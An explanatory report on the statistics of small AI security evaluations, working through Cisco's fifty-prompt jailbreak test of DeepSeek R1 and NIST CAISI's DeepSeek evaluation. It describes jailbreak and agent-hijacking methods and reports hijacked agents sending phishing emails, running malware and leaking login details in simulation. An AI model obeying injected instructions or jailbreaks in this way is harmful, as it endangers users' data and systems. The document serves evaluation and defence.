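# How practitioners weigh small independent AI security evaluations

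## What these evaluations are and why companies read them

In a small independent AI security evaluation, someone other than the developer or a government institute tests AI models using few prompts, tasks or runs. Security firms, consultants and lone researchers publish these tests, and companies read them when choosing which models to deploy, often on a deadline. For example, a security team might have to approve or reject a model by Friday. The product group wants the model because it is cheap, but the developer's safety report covers an older version. The only test of the current version is in a blog post by a security company, which sent the model fifty prompts and reported a percentage. The team has to decide how much weight to give that percentage.

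Decisions of this kind are now common. Of the organizations surveyed for the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026), 64% had a process for assessing the security of their AI tools, up from 37% a year earlier. Companies also have more models to choose from. In a joint investigation with the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that American companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, for their price, adaptability and performance. It warned that the security of these models can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss.

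One small independent evaluation is the network company Cisco's fifty-prompt test of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1. Most such tests appear as grey literature, meaning blog posts, company reports and white papers (such as a security vendor's on its own attack method) published without journal or conference review. *Guidelines for including grey literature and conducting multivocal literature reviews* (Garousi, Felderer and Mäntylä, 2017) grades this literature by how well a reader can establish the author's expertise and how strictly the outlet controls what it publishes. It ranks white papers and government reports highest and blogs lowest. It also warns that grey literature tends to describe its methods poorly. For a security test, this is probably a bigger problem than the lack of peer review, because a reader who knows the method can at least check the arithmetic.

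In a standardized evaluation, a developer, an institute or a benchmark body applies the same fixed, documented procedure to many models. A current example is the Safety Index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), which combines five evaluations and covers 56 models. The company tests closed models through the developer's own service and runs open-weight models locally, without added safety filters. The index is also grey literature, because Artificial Analysis published it on its own website. The term describes how a text was published, so a blog post can report a standardized evaluation.

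### Two things called AI security

"AI security" can mean two things. One is how well a model resists misuse and manipulation. Misuse often takes the form of a jailbreak, a prompt or series of prompts that gets a model to do what it is meant to refuse. Manipulation often takes the form of agent hijacking, also called indirect prompt injection, which targets AI agents (models that use tools and act in several steps). According to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the attacker plants malicious instructions in material the agent will read, such as an email, a website or a code repository, to try to make it send out the user's data or run harmful code.

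The other quality is how good a model is at security work, such as finding flaws in software or writing code without them. The later cases that mainly concern resistance are the Cisco test, the US government's test of DeepSeek, the study of wording and conversation length, and the commissioned test without failures. Those that concern security work are the bugs associated with Claude Mythos, the 121 suspected flaws, and the repeated code-security test.

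A model can do well on one kind of evaluation and badly on the other, and results can also differ within one kind. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) assessed the Chinese model GLM-5.2 in 2026. NIST reported that the model's safeguards allowed help with developing cyberattacks and blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than those of American reference models. But the model appeared potentially more robust against hijacking and jailbreaks than other Chinese open-weight models, and a single "security score" would have hidden these differences.

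It also matters whether the tester examined the model alone or with its scaffold, the software that feeds it material, gives it tools and checks its output. In SC Magazine UK's *Why Testing AI Models in Isolation Misses the Real Security Risk*, Peter Garraghan, whose company Mindgard sells security tests of AI systems, describes an assistant that behaved well in conversation but leaked company data when his team hid database commands inside ordinary requests. Weak access controls and missing input filters caused the leak, so testing the model alone could not have found the problem. Garraghan has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but the example supports it regardless.

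### From a prompt to a score

Every test of this kind has the same parts: items, an attack or task, model settings, runs, a judge and a score. An invented item shows how they fit together.

The item is a request that the model ought to refuse: "Write an email from the payroll office that gets an employee to send back their password." A test of security work would have a file of code in its place. The tester then adds the attack, which turns the bare request into the prompt that the model receives. Say that the tester presents the request as a scene in a novel whose villain needs the email. (In a test of security work this step is the task, for instance an instruction to list every flaw in the file.)

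The tester then chooses the settings. These include the model snapshot, which is one fixed, dated version of a model, whereas the model behind a product name can change. There may also be a system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes the user's request. The temperature controls how much chance affects the choice of each word. Near zero, the model almost always picks the most likely word, and at higher values it picks less likely ones more often. According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from ten governments and bodies with AI testing programmes, outputs still vary at temperature zero, for example because of how a provider's computers group requests. Under the same guidance, testers should record the provider, since two providers can serve the same model with different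 abilities, and note whether safeguards were on. CAISI's 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 is an example of good practice. NIST reported that the centre hosted the model itself, used the developer's recommended temperature and other settings, and first reproduced one of the developer's published results to rule out a faulty set-up.

A run is one execution of one item. The tester sends the payroll prompt five times. The model refuses in runs one, two and five, and writes the email in run three. In run four it opens with "I can't help with stealing passwords" but then writes the email anyway, as a sample for staff training.

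A judge, which may be a person, a rule or another model, then decides which responses count as successes for the attacker. A rule that looks for "I can't" would count one success in five, and a careful human reader would probably count two. Even with the human's count, the score for the item depends on how the tester combines the runs. The item scores zero if only the first run counts, 40% if the score is the share of successful runs, and 100% if any success in five tries is enough.

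The overall result is the attack success rate, the share of harmful goals for which the judge counted an attack on the model as successful. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the name is a little misleading, because the rate usually counts goals achieved, not attacks that worked. If one try succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* independent tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. With *p* at 0.4 and five tries, that is 92%. So if all fifty prompts behaved like the payroll prompt, a tester could correctly report either 40% or 92% for the same model.

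The effect is just as large in practice. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 prompts from an earlier jailbreak study to Meta's Llama 2 7B Chat, with no attack. They drew fifty responses to each prompt at a high temperature, and for 83% of the prompts at least one response counted as a success. The earlier study had reported 31%, using one response per prompt and a different judge.

Tests of security work need a different kind of score. When a model looks for flaws, sensitivity is the share of real flaws it flags, and specificity is the share of sound code it leaves alone. The two need to be read together, because a model that flags everything has perfect sensitivity but zero specificity. Tests of refusal have the same problem. Artificial Analysis also scores whether a model answers harmless requests, because a model that refused everything would otherwise lead its index.

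### Three claims and the evidence they need

An author may use results like these to claim that a failure can happen, that it happens at a certain rate, or that one model is safer than another.

One case is enough to show that a failure can happen. Chouldechova and colleagues call this an "existence proof" and exempt it from most of their criticism because it involves no measurement. The case must be genuine, though. Among the 160 supposedly harmful prompts, they found a request for tips on using adult dating apps, and a model that answers it has not failed. They judged only one in ten prompts in the political activities category a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, although the earlier study had reported success rates above 80% there for two OpenAI models. If the prompt is harmful, the response complies and the settings are recorded, the size of the test hardly matters. Such a failure can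 be decisive for a security team, since practitioners interviewed for *More than Marketing* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) more often described low benchmark scores as a reason to stop a deployment than high scores as a reason to go ahead.

A rate needs more evidence because it also describes prompts that nobody sent. NIST's statistical work on evaluations separates a model's score on a fixed set of items from its performance on the wider population of similar questions. The score is measured directly, but the wider performance has to be estimated, and that estimate depends on whether the items resemble what the model will meet in use. If a tester chose fifty prompts because they looked likely to work, a reader can learn little from them about ordinary traffic.

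Even a fair sample leaves a margin of error, usually stated as a confidence interval. This is the range of true rates compatible with the observed result at a stated level, here 95%. For twenty successes in fifty prompts, the interval runs from about 28% to 54%. When a tester observes no failures, which is called a null result, the interval still extends above zero.

Running the same prompts more times adds less information than collecting the same number of independent responses. Fifty prompts run five times each produce 250 responses, but responses to the same prompt resemble one another, so together they are worth somewhere between 50 and 250 independent observations. This number is called the effective sample size. If the fifty prompts are rewordings of ten requests, it may be closer to ten.

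An author who claims that one model is safer than another needs a reliable rate for each and a reason to think that both rates measure the same thing. The model with twenty successes in fifty has a rate of 40%, compared with 26% for a rival with thirteen in fifty. If the two sets of results are independent, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −4 to +32 percentage points, so the rival may be no safer. Using the same prompts for both models can narrow the interval if the author analyses the results in pairs.

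A larger sample does not make results comparable if they were measured in different ways. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a published comparison in which one jailbreak method had a success rate of 89% and another had 31%. The researchers had picked the most promising of 392 responses to each prompt for the first method, but had taken only one response per prompt for the second.

The judge's errors can also make one model look safer than another. Suppose two models each give 100 responses, 50 of them harmful, and the judge classifies 80 of each model's responses correctly. For the first model, it catches 38 harmful responses and wrongly flags 8 harmless ones, so the measured rate of harmful responses is 46%. For the second, it catches 45 and wrongly flags 15, so the measured rate is 60%. The models are equally safe, and the whole gap comes from the judge's errors. To rule this out, a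 tester has to check a sample of the judge's decisions separately for each model. Chouldechova and colleagues found that jailbreak studies rarely do this.

Readers who must choose a model most want a comparison, and publishers provide it. In July 2026 the non-profit FAR.AI published *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, which compared four leading models by how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each one reliably. The testers broke the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each, while those of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks. FAR.AI tested all four under identical conditions, so differences in method do not distort the comparison. However, the ranking covers only whether models can be made to help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks, so a company worried about leaked customer records would need a different test.

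### Why small tests exist

The obvious reason companies read small independent evaluations is that they come out quickly. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and the US government's assessment, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, came out about eight months later, at the end of September. Official testers can move faster. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), produced jointly with Britain's AI Security Institute, appeared about a week after the Chinese model's release. But it covered only the model's skill at cyber tasks, such as building a working attack from a known flaw, which concerns governments more than buyers.

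Small tests also need little money or staff. Running fifty prompts five times on each of three models produces 750 responses, which one person can collect in an afternoon and read in a few days. Larger efforts need money and staff that outside testers often lack. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science acknowledges this and leaves open which of its recommended steps testers with few resources should prioritize.

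A tester also doesn't need the developer's permission. An ordinary paid account is enough to test a closed model, and a copy of the files and rented computers are enough to test an open-weight one. The developer cannot choose the questions or hold back the answers. A tester can try a new attack on the day it becomes known. NIST found in its experiments with agent hijacking that systems that withstand known attacks can still fail against new ones, so a fixed test goes out of date.

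For many questions, companies have no slower, better test to wait for. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduced draft guidance in January 2026, lists procurement specialists among the readers of evaluation reports and describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". The International Network's guidance leaves out adversarial testing. NIST launched a programme of independent tests on unseen data in July 2026, but began with models that interpret images, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. The Safety Index of December 2026 starts with harms that almost everyone condemns, and Artificial Analysis has left data privacy and malicious tool calls for later versions. A team that wants to know by Friday whether a new model will obey instructions hidden in an invoice may well have only a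 blog post, or whatever tests it can run itself before then.

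## Fifty prompts against DeepSeek R1

On 31 January 2025, Cisco published a blog post on how easily an attacker could jailbreak DeepSeek R1, a new reasoning model then in the news. The researchers came from the University of Pennsylvania and Robust Intelligence, a security company Cisco had bought the year before. They reported that R1 had failed to block any of the fifty harmful requests they tried, and that the assessment had cost less than $50. The result for R1 is very strong, but parts of the post's ranking of models rest on differences of two or five prompts, so the post is a good case for working out what a sample of fifty can prove.

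### How the team ran the test

The requests came from *HarmBench* (2024), a public collection of harmful tasks with a fixed procedure for scoring attacks. It includes 400 text tasks in seven categories, including cybercrime, misinformation and harassment. The team drew fifty at random and used an automated jailbreaking program to try each one on R1 and five other models. It set the temperature to 0, detected refusals automatically and had people verify the successful attacks.

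Four days later, *Adversarial Reasoning at Jailbreaking Time* (Sabbaghi, Kassianik et al., 2025) described the method more fully. The fifty tasks came only from HarmBench's "standard" behaviours, which exclude its copyright tasks. This probably explains why the blog post lists seven categories for HarmBench but six for the test. It also means that the sample represents only part of HarmBench's 400 behaviours.

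According to the paper, the program produces 240 prompts per task at its usual settings, and a task counts as achieved if any of them works. R1's 100% therefore means that at least one prompt got through for each of the fifty tasks. R1 may have refused many others, so the score doesn't establish Cisco's claim that R1 "failed to block a single harmful prompt". If every prompt had an independent 2% chance of success, at least one of 240 would succeed 99% of the time (1 − 0.98^240). Prompts for the same task are not independent, so this overstates the effect, but a model can refuse most attacks and still score close to 100%. On OpenAI's GPT-4o, Sabbaghi and colleagues found that one prompt per task achieved between 28% and 42% of the tasks, depending on the set-up, while the full set of prompts achieved between 78% and 94%. They gave no one-prompt figure for R1.

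### Intervals for six scores

The usual margin of error for a rate comes from the normal approximation, *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the observed rate and *n* the number of prompts. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommended this approach for language-model evaluations in general. It fails for R1 because *p* is 1, which makes the term under the root zero. The interval therefore shrinks to exactly 100%, wrongly implying that no uncertainty remains after fifty prompts. For a model with 48 failures in fifty, the interval extends above 100%.

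Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, showed that the trouble is not confined to such extremes. They simulated 80,000 small evaluations with known true rates and counted how often the interval contained the truth. Even with 100 questions, intervals that should have succeeded 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. For a single rate they recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which needs only a pocket calculator:

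( *p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ) / ( 1 + *z*²/*n* )

For a 95% interval, *z* is 1.96 and *z*² is 3.84. When all *n* attempts succeed, the upper end is 100% and the lower end is *n*/(*n* + *z*²). For R1 that is 50/53.84, or 93%. For the 13 successes in fifty against OpenAI's o1-preview, the centre of the interval is (0.26 + 0.038)/1.077 = 0.277 and the half-width is 1.96 × √(0.00385 + 0.00038)/1.077 = 0.118, so the interval runs from 16% to 40%.

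The table below applies the formula to all six models, which are long out of date. The counts follow from the published percentages, and the Gemini score comes from the paper.

| Model | Tasks achieved, of 50 | Attack success rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 50 | 100% | 93–100% |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 48 | 96% | 87–99% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 43 | 86% | 74–93% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (Google) | 32 | 64% | 50–76% |
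| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 18 | 36% | 24–50% |
| o1-preview (OpenAI) | 13 | 26% | 16–40% |

These intervals account only for random sampling from HarmBench's standard behaviours. They do not cover a different attack or the requests that a company's own users would send. Published margins of error also tend to be too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors in typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small, which means the correct ones would be about 1.7 to 2.5 times as large.

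### Which models the test can tell apart

A reader comparing two models needs an interval for the difference between their rates. Newcombe's method builds one from the two Wilson intervals and is more reliable than the normal approximation for small samples.

| Comparison | Gap in success rate | 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|
| R1 over o1-preview | 74 points | 59 to 84 |
| R1 over GPT-4o | 14 points | 4 to 26 |
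| R1 over Llama | 4 points | −4 to 13 |
| Llama over GPT-4o | 10 points | −2 to 23 |
| Claude over o1-preview | 10 points | −8 to 27 |

Fifty prompts were more than enough to show that R1 was easier to jailbreak than o1-preview under this attack. They do not establish that R1 was worse than Llama. The attack failed on only two of the hundred tasks across those two models, both times against Llama. If the models had been equally vulnerable, both failures would have been against Llama about one time in four. The test also does not establish that o1-preview was safer than Claude.

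The gap between R1 and GPT-4o is borderline. It is statistically significant as a single comparison, but six models make fifteen pairs, and someone who checks all fifteen will sometimes find a significant gap by chance. The gap is no longer significant after the simplest correction, which divides the 5% threshold by fifteen. Cisco's ranking is not the only one with this problem. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for such comparisons, re-analysed a public comparison of many models and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not significant after correction. In Cisco's ranking, three of the five gaps between neighbours are not significant even before correction.

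A gap that isn't statistically significant can still be real, because small samples miss most moderate differences. A test's power is its chance of detecting a real difference, and researchers usually aim for 80%. At that power, the smallest gap a comparison can detect is about (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With *n* = 50 prompts per model and rates (*p*) near 30%, this gives 2.8 × √(0.42/50), or 26 points. A test of this size would detect a true ten-point gap between Claude and o1-preview only about one time in five.

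Reversing the calculation gives the number of prompts a tester needs. Telling a rate of 20% from one of 10% takes 2.8² × (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.9)/0.1², or about 200 prompts per model. Confirming the gap between Claude and o1-preview would have taken about 330 of HarmBench's 400 text behaviours. If the cost grows with the number of prompts, the team could have run all 400 for less than $400, so money was hardly the obstacle.

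A company that has to pick a model anyway may care less about a 5% threshold than about the odds that one model is harder to jailbreak. Bowyer and colleagues point out that the Bayesian method gives those odds directly. With no prior preference between the models, the totals imply a probability of 85 to 90% that o1-preview was harder to jailbreak than Claude, and about the same that Llama was harder to jailbreak than R1. If everything else is equal, that is a sensible reason to favor o1-preview over Claude or Llama over R1, though the true difference could be only one or two percentage points.

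### Comparing the same prompts in pairs

The calculations so far treat each model's fifty results as a separate sample. But the team appears to have used the same fifty tasks for every model, which allows a more precise comparison. Some tasks are easy to achieve against any model and others are hard. A paired analysis removes this shared variation by using only the tasks on which two models' results differ.

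The attack achieved 18 tasks against Claude and 13 against o1-preview. If all 13 were among the 18, the models differ on five tasks, and all five favour o1-preview. If the models were equally vulnerable, each of those five would be a coin toss, and all five would land the same way with probability 2 × (1/2)^5, or 6%, just above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. If the two sets of successes did not overlap at all, the models differ on 31 tasks, split 18 to 13, and coin tosses would give a split at least that uneven 47% of the time. A reader who has only the totals cannot tell which case applies, because the totals are the same in both.

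A paired test therefore needs item-level data, a list of which tasks succeeded against which model. Cisco's post breaks the results down by model and by category of harm, which is not enough. R1 is an exception because the attack succeeded on every task against it, so the pairs can be worked out from the other model's total. Even with those pairs, the comparison with Llama is inconclusive. The models differ on only two tasks, and if they were equally vulnerable, both differences would favor the same model half the time by chance.

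Authors who don't want to publish every result can publish the correlation between two models' scores. In Miller's formula, the squared standard error of the difference is SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × *r* × SE_A × SE_B, where *r* is the correlation. If *r* is 0.5, as in one of Miller's examples, the interval for the difference between Claude and o1-preview narrows to between −3 and +23 points. For two models with equally noisy scores, that correlation narrows the interval as much as doubling the number of prompts would.

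Repeated runs help too. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that the randomness in a model's answers usually adds more noise than the choice of questions. Averaging several runs of each question, together with pairing, can therefore reveal differences several times smaller than would otherwise be detectable. Cisco instead set the temperature to 0 for reproducibility. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, because it changes the model's behaviour and can increase the variation between questions.

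### One model, two scores

The post's figure for o1-preview conflicts with a published one, which is a bigger problem than its margin of error. *Adversarial Reasoning at Jailbreaking Time*, by Sabbaghi and colleagues, lists the same rates as the post for Claude, GPT-4o and Llama, but gives 56% for o1-preview where the post gives 26%. The conference version of the paper still has 56%, and neither source mentions the other's figure. If the paper's figure is right, o1-preview was easier to jailbreak than Claude, with an interval for the gap that runs from just above zero to 37 points. R1 is worse than o1-preview on either figure, by at least 29 points even if 56% is right.

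The stated temperature cannot be right for o1-preview either, at least if the team used OpenAI's ordinary service. Users could not change the temperature of o1 models, according to company documentation quoted in a post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Why is the temperature and top_p of o1 models fixed to 1*. The fixed temperature of 1 probably made the test harder for o1-preview. In experiments on two Llama 2 models, Chouldechova and colleagues found that higher temperatures raised the success rate when one success in 49 tries was enough, although the rate for a single try barely changed except at the highest temperatures.

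Success rates also depend heavily on the attack. When Sabbaghi and colleagues ran two older automated attacks, they succeeded on 16% and 20% of the tasks against o1-preview, and 20% and 28% against Claude. They did not try these attacks on R1, for lack of time and resources, and neither the post nor the paper reports how often R1 complied with plain requests. Other researchers found much lower rates with other tests. Arrieta and Ugarte (2025), in *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1*, ran 1,260 automatically generated test inputs and judged 12% of R1's responses unsafe, compared with 1.2% for OpenAI's o3-mini. They tested the 70-billion-parameter version of R1, not the 671-billion-parameter original. The *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025) gave an updated version, R1-0528, an attack success score of 39.6% on 96 jailbreak prompts. *Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models* (2025) found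 DeepSeek's language models robust against direct harmful requests but brittle under jailbreaks. R1's 100% and 12% come from different tests, so they do not contradict each other, and neither is the model's general failure rate. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, a later Cisco study, warned that a success rate from single prompts may not be enough to base security decisions on.

### Cheap training and third-party guardrails

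One of Cisco's two conclusions that go beyond the scores is that DeepSeek's cost-efficient training methods "may have compromised its safety mechanisms". Cisco lists these methods as reinforcement learning, chain-of-thought self-evaluation (the model checks its own reasoning step by step) and distillation (using a large model to train a smaller one).

This is a causal claim, and the test had no control for it. The six models differ in developer, size, training data and safety training, any of which could explain the scores. The scores also fit the claim badly. According to Cisco, o1-preview was the only other reasoning model tested, and it had the lowest attack success rate in the post. Llama, which is not a reasoning model, did about as badly as R1.

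Comparing R1 with DeepSeek-V3, the company's own non-reasoning model, is closer to a controlled test. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports some evidence that R1 is substantially less safe than V3, and *Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models* also rates R1 as the higher risk. These results suggest that something in the reasoning training made the model less safe, though they offer no evidence about its price. A simpler explanation is that DeepSeek put little work into safety. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* calls R1's failures unsurprising for a model without extensive safety training.

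Cisco also wrote that its research "reaffirms the importance of enterprises using third-party guardrails", meaning filters from an outside supplier that check a model's inputs and outputs. The team did not test R1 with such a filter, so the results from the fifty prompts cannot show whether one would have helped or how many harmless requests it would have blocked. Cisco has a commercial interest in this recommendation because it sells AI security software, which the post mentions twice.

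The advice may still be sound. Sabbaghi and colleagues also attacked Cygnet, a version of Llama 3 with a strict safety filter, and succeeded on at most one task in fifty. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek rates the model's own safety as moderate, comparable to that of a May 2024 version of GPT-4o, and reports a much better level with its "risk control system" switched on. A filter evidently can stop many attacks, but nobody in this case tested whether a company should buy one from a third party.

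### Readers, reporters and decisions

Readers raised several of these points in the comments under the post. One noted that Llama and GPT-4o "don't fare much better". Another asked how confident Cisco was in its claim about training, and suggested that DeepSeek had put little emphasis on safety in the first place. Others asked for a reproducible procedure, the size of the R1 model tested, and a section on limitations. One warned that simple guardrails can protect a finished product, so results for the bare model may mislead executives. Some rejected the premise, either calling the test a measure of censorship or seeing fewer refusals as an advantage. That objection matters less to a company that would be held responsible for what its chatbot writes.

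The evaluation also had several strengths. The researchers sampled at random from a public benchmark rather than picking prompts they knew would work. They ran the same program on six models, had people check the successes, disclosed the cost, and hedged the causal claim with "may". Their paper followed within days, with code. Their main finding also held up. Later that year, NIST reported security shortcomings in DeepSeek's models after a test that included R1. In *Security Stress Test*, FAR.AI reports success rates of 98 to 100% against a successor, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, partly with a public jailbreak written for an earlier model.

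The press mostly reported R1's 100% attack success rate and left out the rest of the ranking. Tangermann's *DeepSeek Failed Every Single Security Test, Researchers Found* gave the score as zero out of fifty, and Gizmodo called R1 the least secure mainstream model to undergo this type of test. *Researchers say they had a ‘100% attack success rate’ on jailbreak attempts* (Dyos, 2025) compared R1 only with o1-preview, the model with the lowest rate, and described the fifty tasks as common jailbreak prompts. Cisco wrote that the smaller training budget "may have" compromised the model, but Capacity Media's *DeepSeek failed all safety tests, responding to harmful prompts, Cisco data reveals* said the researchers argued that it had.

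Some coverage also contained plain errors. TechRadar's *DeepSeek ‘incredibly vulnerable’ to attacks, research claims* attributed GPT-4o's 86% to "GPT 1.5 Pro", a model that does not exist, and Wccftech attributed fifty tests to a different security firm, Adversa. CX Today's *Cisco Researchers Shred DeepSeek, Blast Its “Safety and Security”* was more careful, reporting that R1 had not done considerably worse than Llama or GPT-4o.

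None of these accounts names a company or government that accepted or rejected R1 because of the test. SecurityWeek's *DeepSeek Compared to ChatGPT, Gemini in AI Jailbreak Test* links to reports that Texas had banned DeepSeek from government devices and that Italy had blocked the app, but does not connect either decision with Cisco's result. The headline of the report on Italy gives the protection of users' data as the reason. The analyst firm theCUBE Research passed Cisco's result on to business readers, so the result may well have influenced purchases that nobody made public. The test's influence on research is easier to document, since *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) cites the fifty prompts among its reasons for testing R1 and V3 in Chinese.

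## The US government's test of DeepSeek

On 30 September 2025, eight months after Cisco's post, the US government published its own test of R1. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared three DeepSeek models (R1, an updated version called R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). CAISI used 19 benchmarks, some public and some it had built privately with universities and other federal agencies. Thirteen of the 19 measured performance.

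Both main security findings concern R1-0528, which NIST describes as the most secure of the three DeepSeek models. In the hijacking test, agents running on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents running on American frontier models. Hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on the user's login details, all in a simulated environment. When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models.

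NIST's announcement doesn't give the number of items or attempts behind either finding. This hardly matters for the jailbreak result, since a gap of 86 points would be very unlikely to arise by chance even with only ten requests per model. The hijacking result is harder to use because the announcement gives a ratio without the rates. If 12 is the ratio of two average rates, the American average was at most about 8%, since DeepSeek's can't exceed 100%. But it could have been 5%, with DeepSeek at 60%, or 0.5%, with DeepSeek at 6%. A company planning to let an agent read its email would want to know the actual rates.

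According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, CAISI ran the models from downloaded files rather than through the developers' services. That can only be true of the DeepSeek models and gpt-oss, because OpenAI and Anthropic do not release the files for the other three. Running a model locally prevents its provider from changing it during the test. It also leaves out any filters that DeepSeek adds to its own service, and DeepSeek has reported much better safety with its filters on. The 94% therefore applies to a company that downloads the model and adds no safeguards, and it may overstate the risk of using DeepSeek's own service.

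### When two success rates can be compared

CAISI's 94% and Cisco's 100% may not measure the same thing, so the first may not confirm the second. Chouldechova and colleagues treat an attack success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, just as a survival rate in a drug trial is an estimate for all similar patients. They say that comparing such estimates requires conceptual coherence, meaning that the underlying probabilities are worth comparing, and measurement validity, meaning that each rate measures its own probability well. A trial that compared three-year survival on an old drug with two-year survival on a new one would fail the first condition, however many patients it enrolled.

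To say what a rate estimates, a tester has to specify what counts as a success, which harmful goals the attacker might have, the conditions of the attack, and how the test combines the results for each goal. The last of these caused the problem in the published comparison mentioned earlier, where one jailbreak method scored 89% and another 31%.

The first method, Generation Exploitation, varies the settings that control how a model picks its words. It produced 392 responses per prompt, eight from each of 49 settings. The second method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, searches for a string of characters that, when added to the prompt, makes the model comply. It ran for 500 steps but produced only one response, using the final string.

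If a prompt has just a 1% chance of success on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in 392 independent attempts is

1 − (1 − 0.01)^392 = 1 − 0.99^392 ≈ 98%.

An attacker could raise the success rate from 1% to 98% by repeating the request, without using a new method. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer comparison would have given the second method 392 attempts as well, using strings from its intermediate steps.

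Two tests can use the same number of jailbreaks and still produce results that aren't comparable. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI sent models 30 malicious requests about cyberattacks, tried 30 public jailbreaks, and reported the result for whichever jailbreak worked best against each model. Cisco instead counted a task as achieved if any prompt worked on it. If each of 30 jailbreaks had an independent 10% chance of working on each request, a model would score 96% (1 − 0.9^30) under Cisco's rule. Under CAISI's rule it would typically score about 23%, because the most successful jailbreak would, by chance, work on about seven of the 30 requests. If a tester then tried that jailbreak on new requests, its success rate would fall back to around 10%.

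CAISI avoided this last problem in its hijacking test of GLM-5.2. It chose the best attack for each model on one set of scenarios, then measured that attack's success rate on another. Cisco could have done something similar with little effort.

### How far CAISI confirmed Cisco's result

CAISI's test supports Cisco's main finding, that DeepSeek's models were easy to jailbreak, and in one respect strengthens it. R1 could have refused most of Cisco's prompts and still scored 100%, whereas CAISI reached 94% with one technique. If the requests and the judge are the same, an attacker who can try many prompts will always do at least as well as one limited to a single prompt from that set. A high success rate with one technique therefore indicates a more vulnerable model than the same rate with the best of many.

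The two results are also more convincing together because the teams used different attacks and, as far as the published descriptions show, different requests, so a quirk in one test would be unlikely to turn up in the other. NIST didn't explain in its announcement how CAISI chose its technique. If CAISI picked the most effective of many, luck may have raised the score a little, but it could not have raised it to 94% against a model that usually refuses.

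But CAISI did not confirm Cisco's ranking. It tested none of the other five models in the post, so it could not check whether R1 was worse than Llama or whether o1-preview was safer than Claude. Attacks on American models succeeded between 26% and 96% of the time in Cisco's test, depending on the model, and 8% of the time in CAISI's. The newer models may have been better protected, Cisco's attack may have been stronger, or both. CAISI's evaluation also lacked the control needed to test Cisco's claim that cheap training had weakened R1's safety.

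The hijacking test is new evidence because Cisco tested only jailbreaks. It is probably the more useful result for a company building agents, since the attacker in a hijacking is a stranger who has sent the company a document, whereas the attacker in a jailbreak is the user.

### When the judge is wrong

Measurement validity depends largely on the judge. Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the rate that a tester should expect to measure with an imperfect one:

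expected measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Here α is the true rate of harmful responses. TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of harmful responses that the judge flags, and FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of harmless responses that it flags.

For the two equally safe models described earlier, the formula gives 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 46% and 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 60%. The judge's overall accuracy is the same for both models, so a tester who checked only that would not notice a problem.

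A tester who knows the judge's error rates can correct for them by rearranging the formula:

α = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

This is (0.46 − 0.16)/0.60 for the first model and (0.60 − 0.30)/0.60 for the second, so both come out at 50%. The correction is only as accurate as the tester's estimates of the error rates.

Such errors occur in practice. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two different judges often mistook Claude 2.1's unusual way of responding safely for compliance, something the researchers rarely saw with other models. They also cite other work in which judges were fooled by responses where the model had made things up.

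The judge's errors could not explain CAISI's gap between 94% and 8%, though they could easily explain a gap of 10 or 15 points. If both groups of models had really complied half of the time, the judge would have had to flag at least 88% of DeepSeek's harmless responses and miss at least 84% of the American models' harmful ones, and no usable judge is that inaccurate.

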